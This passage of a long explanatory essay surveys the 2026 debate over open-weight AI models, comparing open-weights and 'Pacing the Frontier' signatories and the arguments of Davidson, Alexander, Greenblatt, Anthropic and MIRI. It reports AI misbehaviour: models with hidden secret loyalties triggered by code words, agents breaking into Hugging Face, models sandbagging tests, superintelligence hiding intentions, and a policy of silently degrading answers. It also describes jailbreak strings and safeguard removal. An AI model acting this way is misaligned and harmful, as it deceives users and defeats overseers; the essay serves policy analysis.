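| Nvidia | Original signatory | None known |

OpenAI backed both the open-weights letter and the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. When it endorsed the statement, it said it hoped to work with the US government, other laboratories and "the open-source community". Anthropic backed only the statement. Microsoft and Nvidia appear to have backed only the letter, but the table does not show that they opposed the statement. Organisations signed the letter, whereas individuals signed the statement, so a company could support the statement only by making a separate announcement.

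OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed the open-weights letter by 28 July, and their employees account for 583 of the 1,134 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, or 51%. These employees' own views on openness may differ from their employers'.

### Employees who departed from their employers

People from Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which their employers had not visibly endorsed. But no company is known to have told its staff that it opposed the document, so calling any of the signatories rebels would be an exaggeration.

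Meta was an original signatory of the open-weights letter, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an opinion piece that summer that called it dangerous to think that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wrote that AI was progressing faster than society might be ready for. These positions are compatible, since a company can fear both a reckless race and a monopoly. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines expressed both fears in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. He thinks many proposals for a pause would put AI in too few hands, and he signed because he wants people to design a better mechanism before a crisis.

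The clearest disagreement with an employer over openness came from roon, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier* under that name. He wrote that nobody could consistently expect AGI and favour open source, though OpenAI had signed the open-weights letter. Mowshowitz thinks open frontier models cannot be made safe, but in *AI #179 Part 2* he says roon overstated the point, because someone can expect AGI and still support open models up to some level of capability. The programmer antirez strongly believes that AI may soon be very dangerous, yet he considers open weights the mildest of the risks.

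Dean Ball also fits badly into roon's scheme. He defended openness as the default in 2024, when he analysed the public comments to the NTIA. By July 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

### Were any of the open-weights signatories worried about catastrophe?

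EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that trained Pythia, criticised SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the open-weights letter in 2026. Gonçalo Paulo, one of its researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, also signed the open-weights letter.

Many people go into interpretability because they want to make powerful AI safe, but researchers in the field need model weights to do their jobs, whatever they expect from AI. We also can't infer an organisation's beliefs from one employee's signature. EleutherAI and Goodfire may be concerned about AI risk, but their signatures alone aren't enough to establish that.

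OpenAI is a better example because it signed the open-weights letter and also said publicly that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman took both positions on a single visit to Congress. Mowshowitz quotes a reporter's notes in which Altman calls the employees' petition "very important" and open source an "important part of the ecosystem".

### How much a signature tells us

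OpenAI also gave up little by signing, since the letter didn't oblige any signatory to release a model. Mowshowitz dismisses the late additions of OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as attempts to be on the popular side without giving anything up. He is not neutral, but the timing supports him. By that weekend it was more awkward to be absent from the list than to be on it, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks were accusing Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Because refusing exposed Anthropic to this criticism, its refusal is better evidence of real disagreement than a late signature is of agreement. But Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it also had a commercial reason to refuse.

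*Pacing the Frontier* has a different problem because people with very different beliefs could sign it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell calls it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Mowshowitz thinks the statement's vagueness is deliberate and wise because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone, was glad the statement existed but thought it was far too soft.

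Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped draft the statement, so it was not purely a staff revolt. His account makes the statement better evidence of what the company was willing to say in public, and somewhat weaker evidence of what its staff would have written on their own.

Not signing is even harder to interpret. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, divided each company's number of signatories on the evening of 28 July by its headcount on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. The headcounts are rough and include people in sales and other jobs far from research. The other 90% or more of employees at each company might have disagreed, feared for their careers, or not seen the statement on its first day.

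*Pacing the Frontier* was for employees of frontier AI companies, and the open-weights letter was for organisations, mostly businesses. Many of the people whose views matter most here, such as independent safety researchers and pause advocates, therefore had no obvious place on either list.

### What Washington did next

Lawmakers responded to the July events within days, though mostly to the runaway agents. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend domestic work on models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". The employees, however, had asked for an international effort. The Center for AI Safety reported that the United States and China were planning talks on AI for September. The two governments did agree to a dialogue that month, but they are still a long way from having tools that could verify a slowdown.

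Supporters of open weights got a mixed response from Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems. On Mowshowitz's reading, it would apply only to models that a company hosts, so open weights would be exempt. The Assembly's analysis had said much the same of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. The letter's signatories had defended distillation as a technique but accepted targeted rules against unlawful copying, so they could support or oppose that bill depending on how broadly it was written.

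No comparable coalition formed to demand a ban on open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports finding nobody who would admit to leading the opposition to open weights. Some of the Trump administration leaned against them because of China. Most AI safety organisations stayed quietly neutral, and the blog's author, who worries about superintelligent AI, didn't know of any that had campaigned mainly on open weights. A few had proposed policies that would rule out some open models, but they treated this as a side effect.

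## Why do some people who fear an AI catastrophe defend open models?

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can defend open models if they think closing them would make a different catastrophe more likely, or wouldn't prevent the one they fear. Some worry about what a company or a president might do with AI that nobody else has. Others want outsiders to be able to study the models or use them for defence, and some doubt that restrictions would keep models away from anyone. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doesn't expect open weights to last, but he thinks people who fear AI have better things to campaign about.

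### When only a few people have the best AI

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, believes that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks, biological weapons and "other civilizational dangers". In July 2026 he published *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, where he accepts that people who take those dangers seriously will want to centralise access. But a handful of private companies would then decide who can work at the frontier and what they can research, and he writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after criticism. Konwinski's complaint is that the company assumed the decision was its to make. (Databricks offers its customers open models, so he also has a commercial interest in them.)

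Konwinski doesn't describe how concentration would turn into catastrophe, but Tom Davidson of the Forethought Institute, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar do in a 2025 paper on coups. Davidson also discussed the paper on the AXRP podcast (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025) and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs many helpers, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plot. Advanced AI could do much of the helpers' work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' use of their own unreleased models, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and start using it to gain power.

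Davidson is especially worried about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person without anybody else knowing. Such a model might slant its advice to politicians every day, or it might run military systems faithfully until a coup. It could also help build its successors and pass the loyalty on.

Plots like these are much easier if the plotters have far better AI than the people who might stop them, so Davidson wants developers to share capabilities as widely as they safely can. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a law could create such a gap. A government could take over an AI company, declare the technology too dangerous for general use, and leave everyone else with obsolete models. People who had supported the restrictions for safety reasons would then have helped the plotters.

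But the people who might stop a coup don't need to be able to download the model. Davidson says his reasoning favours two or three frontier projects over one, because a second developer could check the first one's models for secret loyalties, but it doesn't favour ten projects or "open sourcing superhuman AI". He would also decide separately who gets each dangerous capability. The best strategic advice might go to a hundred employees, a hundred members of Congress from each party, and people in the executive, the courts and the intelligence agencies, while developers could block help with biological weapons entirely. Wider release could make some coups easier. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, warns that once open models have similar hacking abilities, a smaller group could disrupt important digital systems at a moment that suits it.

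A defender of open weights can reply that someone has to draw up the list of recipients in Davidson's scheme, and a government planning to seize power would want to change it. The government could cut off the opposition's accounts, but it couldn't easily delete weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. This is a good argument for having some capable open models, but they would offer less protection against the executive in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, who has an unreleased model. Davidson also notes that users can increasingly get better results by spending more on computing, so two groups with the same weights may have very different abilities.

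Konwinski proposes more than releasing weights. He wants a "research commons" that would pool public, philanthropic and corporate money to give academics frontier-scale computing and access to the best models. He concedes that it wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets, and he says he isn't asking for "openness at all costs".

### Safety research outside the companies

Finding a secret loyalty would take more than talking to the model. Davidson suggests starting with a wide range of test questions, but a well-hidden loyalty might show only when a prompt contains a particular code word. Researchers with the weights could search for inputs that produce suspicious outputs, or look for signs of the loyalty inside the model. He thinks the most promising check may be to inspect how the developer assembled the training data, which open weights alone don't allow. Ai2's *Who gets to understand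 AI* likewise argues that outsiders need the data, code and checkpoints to test a developer's claims about safety.

Few closed developers give outsiders the access to their best models that many safety researchers need. Interpretability researchers need to examine a model's internals, and others want to fine-tune a model to find out whether its safeguards survive, or to study a version that never refuses requests. If you think nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, and that people outside the companies could help work it out, this lack of access is a serious drawback of keeping models closed.

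EleutherAI, which independent researchers founded in 2020, took this view before most people had heard of language models. According to a statement by Stella Biderman, who leads it, the researchers felt that OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 was holding back research on such models' abilities, limitations and biases. So they trained similar models and released three, each the largest open-source language model in the world at the time. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* calls safety possibly the most important problem anyone could work on, and says the group is "quite certain" that releasing such a model would do more good than harm because it would enable more safety research.

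Their later work supports part of that claim. EleutherAI's 2023 Pythia models let researchers study how a model changes during training, and the group now runs programmes in interpretability and the safety of open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote the paper, most of which is about the risks of open weights. Davidson goes further and thinks safety research might have benefited enormously if OpenAI had released GPT-4's weights from the start.

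A company could let approved researchers examine and fine-tune a model on its own servers without releasing the weights to everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks open models are useful for safety work, concedes in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025) that better access of this kind would make the benefits of open models "substantially lower". One commenter on his post doubted that the benefits were large, having found little sign that safety researchers used the full R1 or V3 models. The commenter thought they mostly worked with much smaller models, which a developer could release with less danger. The reply was that people did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move to bigger ones.

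Vetted access also lets the company decide who may investigate it. A researcher with an unwelcome finding might worry about losing access, and a vetting scheme in 2020 could well have turned away EleutherAI's founders, who had no institutional backing. Still, the case for open weights as a research tool would be much weaker if closed developers gave independent researchers secure access to the internals of their best models and couldn't withdraw it at will.

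### Giving defenders the same tools

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, named his position "d/acc" in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" comes from "accelerationism", and the "d" stands for "defensive", as well as words such as "decentralised" and "democratic". In the same essay, he argues that AI differs from earlier technologies and requires unusual care.

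He observes that some technologies mainly help attackers and others mainly help defenders. When attack is easy, people may accept a powerful authority that watches everyone, and that authority could itself become dangerous. People don't need one when they can easily protect themselves, so he wants them to speed up defensive technologies, such as vaccines, air filtering and more secure software, and spread them widely.

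D/acc doesn't imply that developers should publish every model. An air filter protects people and is useless as a weapon, but a model that can find security holes will find them for anyone, so releasing it would also help attackers.

In cybersecurity, the usual answer is that attackers will get AI hacking tools anyway. The programmer antirez argues that maintainers of open-source software who are left out of the companies' access programmes will miss bugs they could have found, while well-resourced attackers can get access to frontier models or train open ones for hacking. The July open-weights letter, which Microsoft steered, makes a similar case. How much open models help defenders depends on whether defenders install their fixes before attackers exploit the same bugs.

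The answer is much weaker in biology. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast, and fitting filters in every public building would take years. Greenblatt thinks screening orders for synthetic DNA would reduce the risk from open models, and that very advanced defences might eventually remove it, but he says these measures aren't in place yet. Someone who accepts Buterin's reasoning could therefore support open models that are good at computer security and still want developers to withhold ones that are good at virology.

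Developers may not be able to separate abilities that neatly. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open models public goods and lists separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence as a research problem. Casper and colleagues report that removing biological material from training data has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, though another attempt failed. They consider it an open question whether the method can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro left most of the model's hacking ability intact.

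Thinking Machines also proposes releasing models in stages and helping defenders prepare in the meantime. This gives up some openness for a while, but it fits Buterin's aim better than giving everyone the weights on the same day.

### Where people go when access is cut off

Opponents of restricting open models often say that restrictions would drive AI use out of sight. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, develops this argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). He compares AI to nuclear energy as a technology with catastrophic potential, though his main concern is poorer countries' access to AI. Citing other researchers, he reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer GPUs, the chips that run most AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. Most countries can't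 train a frontier model, so open weights are one of the few ways they can get a model that they can adapt and control.

Gomes expects that if governments restricted open weights without offering a substitute, some people would use unauthorised tools, send their data to foreign providers, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people were doing, and the danger might not fall much. He adds that some danger would remain even if everyone used closed models, because researchers have stripped the safeguards from one of OpenAI's closed models through the company's fine-tuning service.

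His evidence is suggestive, but it comes from other kinds of restriction. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of export-controlled Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations prohibited. Neither example shows how many people would look for banned weights, or how many would settle for a legal closed model.

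A bigger problem with the claim about visibility is that regulators have little visibility to lose, because nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models now, as Casper and colleagues point out. Gomes himself notes that programs for running models at home put their use beyond the monitoring that cloud services allow. His argument works best for people who use open models through a hosting company, since a ban might push them onto private machines.

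Gomes's figures on computing also suggest how a restriction could work. Chasing copies of a published model is hopeless, but few organisations can train a new frontier model, and most of the necessary hardware is in two countries. If the United States and China both stopped their developers from publishing such models, few others could publish one. Gomes would answer that a restriction in one country can't contain models from another, such as R1. This is a strong argument against an American ban, but a much weaker one against an agreement between the two countries. He accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

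### Fearing AI and leaving open weights alone

Alexander worries about superintelligent AI and expects criminals to misuse open models, but in an August 2026 post for Astral Codex Ten he argued that people like him should stay neutral on open weights. He reasons that politicians resist paying to prevent a disaster and then overreact once one happens, as they did with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID. He concludes that campaigning for preventive action takes a lot of effort, and he would do it only where the first small disaster would come too late to prompt a useful response.

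He thinks an AI takeover is such a case. A superintelligent system that wanted power would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so nobody should expect a warning, and alignment research might take years. By contrast, if criminals use open models for hacking, companies will lose billions of dollars and governments will respond long before the internet collapses. He expects a similarly early response to biological attacks. The median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed nobody, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and he expects the government to panic and "ban everything".

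He also sees little hope of winning the fight against open weights now, because the coalition for them is strong and sincere. He has some sympathy for that coalition, since open models might let people enter an age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" instead of "corporate serfs". He would like to give their defenders a chance to prove him wrong.

Alexander acknowledges that the warning might never come. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attacks between the time AI makes bioterrorism twice as effective and the time it makes it a thousand times as effective. But he thinks that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

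An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that reply. Suppose serious attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and within one year AI goes from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no attempt in that year is e^(−0.5), about 61%, so there would probably be no warning. If AI raised the rate to four attempts a year, the chance would fall to e^(−4), about 2%. For an attempt to serve as a warning, investigators would also have to notice that the attacker had used AI. And a ban would come too late for the model the attacker used, because copies would still be in circulation.

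Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion despite estimating that some open models would cause many deaths. In June 2025 he considered open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and guessed that releasing them would kill around 100,000 people a year, averaged over all possible outcomes. Most of those expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID, which he says killed about 30 million people. He puts that chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies either a chance of about 0.3% or a deadlier pandemic. He calls the estimate very uncertain.

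He still thought that releasing such models was probably worth it, because outside safety research and greater public awareness would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He puts that risk at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other AI dangers at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion of eight billion people. A year of open release would then prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000. Someone who expected only 1.6 million deaths would need a reduction of one part in 16. On this reasoning, people who are more afraid of a takeover should be more willing to tolerate open models.

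The same calculation would count against open release if it made a takeover even slightly more likely, for example by helping outsiders build more capable AI, because the harm would far exceed the 100,000 deaths. Greenblatt recognises this and doesn't claim to have fully justified his view that the net effect is good. He won't campaign for releases that would mean "a large tax in blood", and he thinks people who mainly fear a takeover shouldn't campaign against them either. He would press companies to keep their safety promises, test their models properly, remove virology from the training data of open models and support DNA screening.

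One commenter thought people should still say in advance that such releases are a terrible idea, so that they have credibility if things go wrong. Alexander's position allows for that, since he would make his prediction publicly. He would also support good policies that happened to hurt open weights, as long as their supporters admitted it.

### What happens to these arguments as models improve

The fear of concentrated power applies at every level of AI capability, and it becomes more pressing as AI replaces more of the people someone would need to seize power. But Davidson doesn't think it justifies releasing weights indefinitely. He would publish a model by default if its developer could be very confident that it posed no risk of an irreversible catastrophe. If there were even a small risk of one, he would go very slowly. Konwinski doesn't name a level of capability at which he would stop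 releasing weights.

Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 1.5 times, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He thinks they would probably also be harmful if models could greatly accelerate biological weapons research. Even then, he isn't sure campaigning against open weights would be worthwhile, since he doubts large companies would want to give such models away. One commenter worried that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, leading the company to release it without knowing what it could do.

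The first of those thresholds may be close if *Pacing the Frontier* is right about how soon companies could automate AI research, since open models trail closed ones by only months.

Buterin's argument has no single threshold, because defenders may keep up in one field and fall behind in another. But he doesn't assume defence will always be enough. In a January 2025 follow-up, he discussed giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous, which would slow both open and closed developers. Antirez wants an international safety organisation to judge models once they are dangerous enough, and he thinks that point is near.

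Gomes's plan is hard to reconcile with open weights at the frontier. He wants AI chips that can prove what they are running, and one of his starting rules would tie models at roughly today's frontier to approved hardware so that nobody could make unauthorised copies. People could perhaps still obtain such a model, but they couldn't copy it freely or run it anywhere they liked. Older chips would remain outside the rule for years. Gomes also admits that governments could abuse the controls to watch researchers or shut down rivals, the kind of power Konwinski fears. He would require several parties to approve any shutdown and open the records to independent auditors.

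Alexander's neutrality depends less on how capable open models are than on how far they trail closed ones. He assumes closed models lead by about six months, during which the companies that make them could discover a danger, warn everyone and use their stronger models to prepare. If an open model caught up, the companies would not have that time, and the people who downloaded the model might be the first to discover what it could do.

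## Why do others who fear one want powerful models kept closed or not built?

People who fear an AI catastrophe and distrust open weights want different things. Some would keep only dangerous models closed and let developers publish any that pass safety tests. Anthropic's leaders want tests too, but they worry even more about which country builds the most powerful AI. Pause advocates don't want anyone to build more powerful models for now, so they object to closed laboratories like Anthropic as much as to open-weight developers like Moonshot. All three groups worry that a developer who publishes a dangerous model can never take it back.

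### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that sells access to a closed model can see what customers ask the model. It can suspend an account that seems to be preparing an attack, limit how many requests anyone sends, and inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning. None of this works on a copy that someone runs on their own hardware, because there is no account to suspend and the developer never sees the prompts. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that developers can't put safeguards back into a model they don't control.

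Developers usually add safeguards before they publish a model, but people who download it can remove them. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter anyone could disable by deleting one line of code. The filter was easy to disable because it was separate from the model. Refusals that a developer trains into the weights take more work to remove, though often not much. According to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models without their safeguards, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025.

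Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The method also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers could not access.

Few people can afford to train a large model, but many more can afford to run one. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and between 0.2 and 6 cents to run for each 750-word prompt. The largest open models of 2026 need far more hardware, but an attacker can rent it and may need only a few good answers.

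A developer's control over a closed model is useful only if the developer exercises it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem, according to Mishcon de Reya. The firm also notes that OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse cyber tasks for the test, while the defenders had to work with commercial models that restricted the abilities they needed. But OpenAI could stop its own agents once it had found them, which nobody could have done with a published model running on strangers' computers.

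### Publishing only the models that pass

Seger and colleagues made an early case for deciding model by model whether to publish. Two of them, Noemi Dreksler and Jonas Schuett, also worked on the 2023 survey of AGI specialists, most of whom favoured a similar rule. Seger and colleagues accept that open source has done far more good than harm for most software and most AI so far. But they argue that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

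The argument depends on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publishing ordinary software gives attackers little advantage, because they could often find its flaws without seeing the code and defenders can usually fix those flaws completely.

AI models are harder to fix than other software. Researchers often can't tell why a model behaves dangerously, and their fixes tend to be partial. Even users who mean no harm may refuse a safety update, because it often makes the model do less. Seger and colleagues conclude that publishing AI models favours attackers more than publishing software does. They call this conclusion tentative, because the balance will differ between models and defences may improve.

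They therefore want developers to assess the risks before release, including what someone could do by fine-tuning the model. This test is much harder for an open model to pass than a closed one, because the developer has to consider how dangerous the model would be if someone removed its safeguards and trained it on the worst data available. If the risk is too high, the developer could release the model in stages or give researchers and auditors controlled access, and perhaps publish the weights once society is better prepared. Seger and colleagues doubt that every company would do this voluntarily, so they want governments to enforce it with licences, liability or fines where the stakes are high enough.

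In 2023 they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks, and developers have published several generations since. In *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety, since each generation is more capable than the last. Their warning is reasonable, but it would apply to every future model. So anyone who wants release to depend on how dangerous a model is needs tests that can tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

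Özcan and her co-authors at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose tiers of access. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as they apply for data from medical collections like UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the model's weights. If a developer couldn't release a model safely in any of these ways, it wouldn't release it. Özcan and her co-authors accept that this might leave most of the world without access to some models.

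Downloads for approved researchers look like the weakest tier. Meta tried something similar in 2023, when it gave researchers the weights of the first LLaMA case by case. According to Seger and colleagues, the weights leaked about a week later. A single careless or dishonest researcher can make the weights public, so the sandbox seems a better choice for any dangerous model.

The bigger gap is that no agreed thresholds exist. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop them with experts in fields like biosecurity, but for now each company decides for itself. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than others already available. Petropoulos and colleagues call this standard a moving target, because each time a company publishes a more dangerous model, the standard becomes easier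 for the next one to meet. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both backed a conditional rule of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024. The year before, Bengio had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 20%, according to a MIRI paper on a possible treaty. The paper he later wrote with Casper and colleagues concludes that managing the risks of open weights will take openness about "research, methods, and evaluations -- not just weights". So Bengio wants developers to be more open about how they test models, whether or not they publish the weights. We learn less about Hinton's view from his support for SB 1047, because he could back the bill without saying which weights he would keep private.

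### What Anthropic wants

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in a statement on its website on 27 July 2026, three days after the open-weights letter. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning open weights as a category.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has. That government might then gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people far more thoroughly than it can today. Open weights have little to do with this fear, because Amodei thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

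His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems. Here he thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed ones, because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them. But he doesn't see how stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

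Amodei proposes three measures instead. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier with far less computing than training from scratch. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate out of self-interest on preventing biological weapons.

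The measures on chips and distillation are meant to keep the United States ahead, and would apply even if Chinese companies kept all their weights private. Mishcon de Reya objects that this is an argument about capability in "the wrong state's hands", which may be sound American policy but isn't a safety argument. But it does seem to concern safety, because a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe on most definitions. An American lead still doesn't protect people from an American company or president who misuses the same technology, which is what Konwinski and Davidson worry about.

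Mandatory testing matters most for open weights, but its effect depends on what happens to a model that fails, which Amodei doesn't specify. A closed developer could respond to a bad result by filtering requests and watching for suspicious users. An open developer would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model itself or keep the weights private. Regulators could therefore give two companies the same test and let one sell its model while stopping the other from publishing an equally capable one. This could become a ban on open weights for the most capable models, though not for open weights in general. Amodei hopes technical progress will help, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make open models safer.

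He also rejects what he takes to be the open-weights letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, though he accepts much of what it says about competition and customers' control over their own systems. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years at best, he says, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID vaccines quickly.

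The letter's signatories had acknowledged that open weights carry real risks, so they might accept his example and still think defenders gain more than attackers overall. Amodei would settle such questions by rigorous testing before release. Tests can measure whether a model helps a beginner with the steps needed to make a virus, but not how quickly a government would develop and distribute a vaccine, which his argument about biology also depends on.

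### Would mandatory tests protect the companies already in the lead?

Anthropic sells closed models, so its critics suspect it wants rules its competitors can't afford to follow. As Mishcon de Reya summarises the charge, Anthropic is using safety and China to justify compliance costs that only large laboratories can pay, and "the open scene quietly dies". Amodei replies that the tests he has in mind would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. He also says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal.

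Mishcon de Reya thinks an exemption based on capability is the right answer to the charge. But somebody has to set the threshold, and the firm doesn't want AI companies to do that alone. If regulators set it too low, small teams would face the costs after all.

The exemption helps open-weight developers near the frontier much less. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot claims nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 at coding, would almost certainly count as sufficiently capable. Moonshot could also take customers from Anthropic, and it would have fewer ways to deal with a failed test. Anthropic could therefore benefit from the tests even if Amodei is entirely sincere. But his motives aren't evidence of whether a particular model can help someone make a virus, and independent testers could check that without relying on Anthropic's word.

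Mishcon de Reya's more basic objection is that keeping weights closed only delays access to powerful models, because people steal them, open alternatives improve, and governments train their own. The firm thinks security engineers should design systems to withstand attackers who have the best AI tools, just as cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the algorithm.

This is good advice for computer security whatever happens to open weights, though it's harder to follow in biology. Seger and colleagues are thinking of buying time when they suggest that a model could become safe to publish later. A year's delay is valuable only if people use it to prepare.

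### Why pause advocates object to closed laboratories too

Keeping the weights private doesn't help much if the company that holds them loses control of its model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty starts from the view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. On that view, it makes no difference whether the builder is Anthropic or an open-weight developer.

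*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what people want. Some closed laboratories hope that earlier AI systems will solve this problem for them, which Scher and colleagues call "an irresponsible gamble". They also argue that if a company did build a superintelligent system that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They are as worried about concentrated power as many defenders of open weights, but they want to prevent it by stopping anyone from building the system.

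Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that limited the total number of calculations in an AI training run. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The table gives the draft's limits and how long someone would need to reach each one with 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculated the first and last times, and the middle one follows from the same assumptions.

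| Limit | What the draft requires above it | Time to reach it with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | A report in advance and approval from US and Chinese inspectors | About a week |
| 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | A ban | About ten weeks |
| 10²⁴ operations in any training run | A ban | About two years |

These limits would stop frontier development at both open and closed laboratories. According to MIRI, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, over ten times the highest limit. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two of the best-known open-weight models of that year, used about three and five times that limit, respectively. The coalition could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

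Scher and colleagues, like Amodei, rely on controlling chips. Amodei would deny chips to China to preserve the American lead, but their proposed treaty would give up that lead, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every large training run that remained legal. Scher and colleagues list this as a drawback, but they don't think a national lead could keep anyone safe for long. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months.

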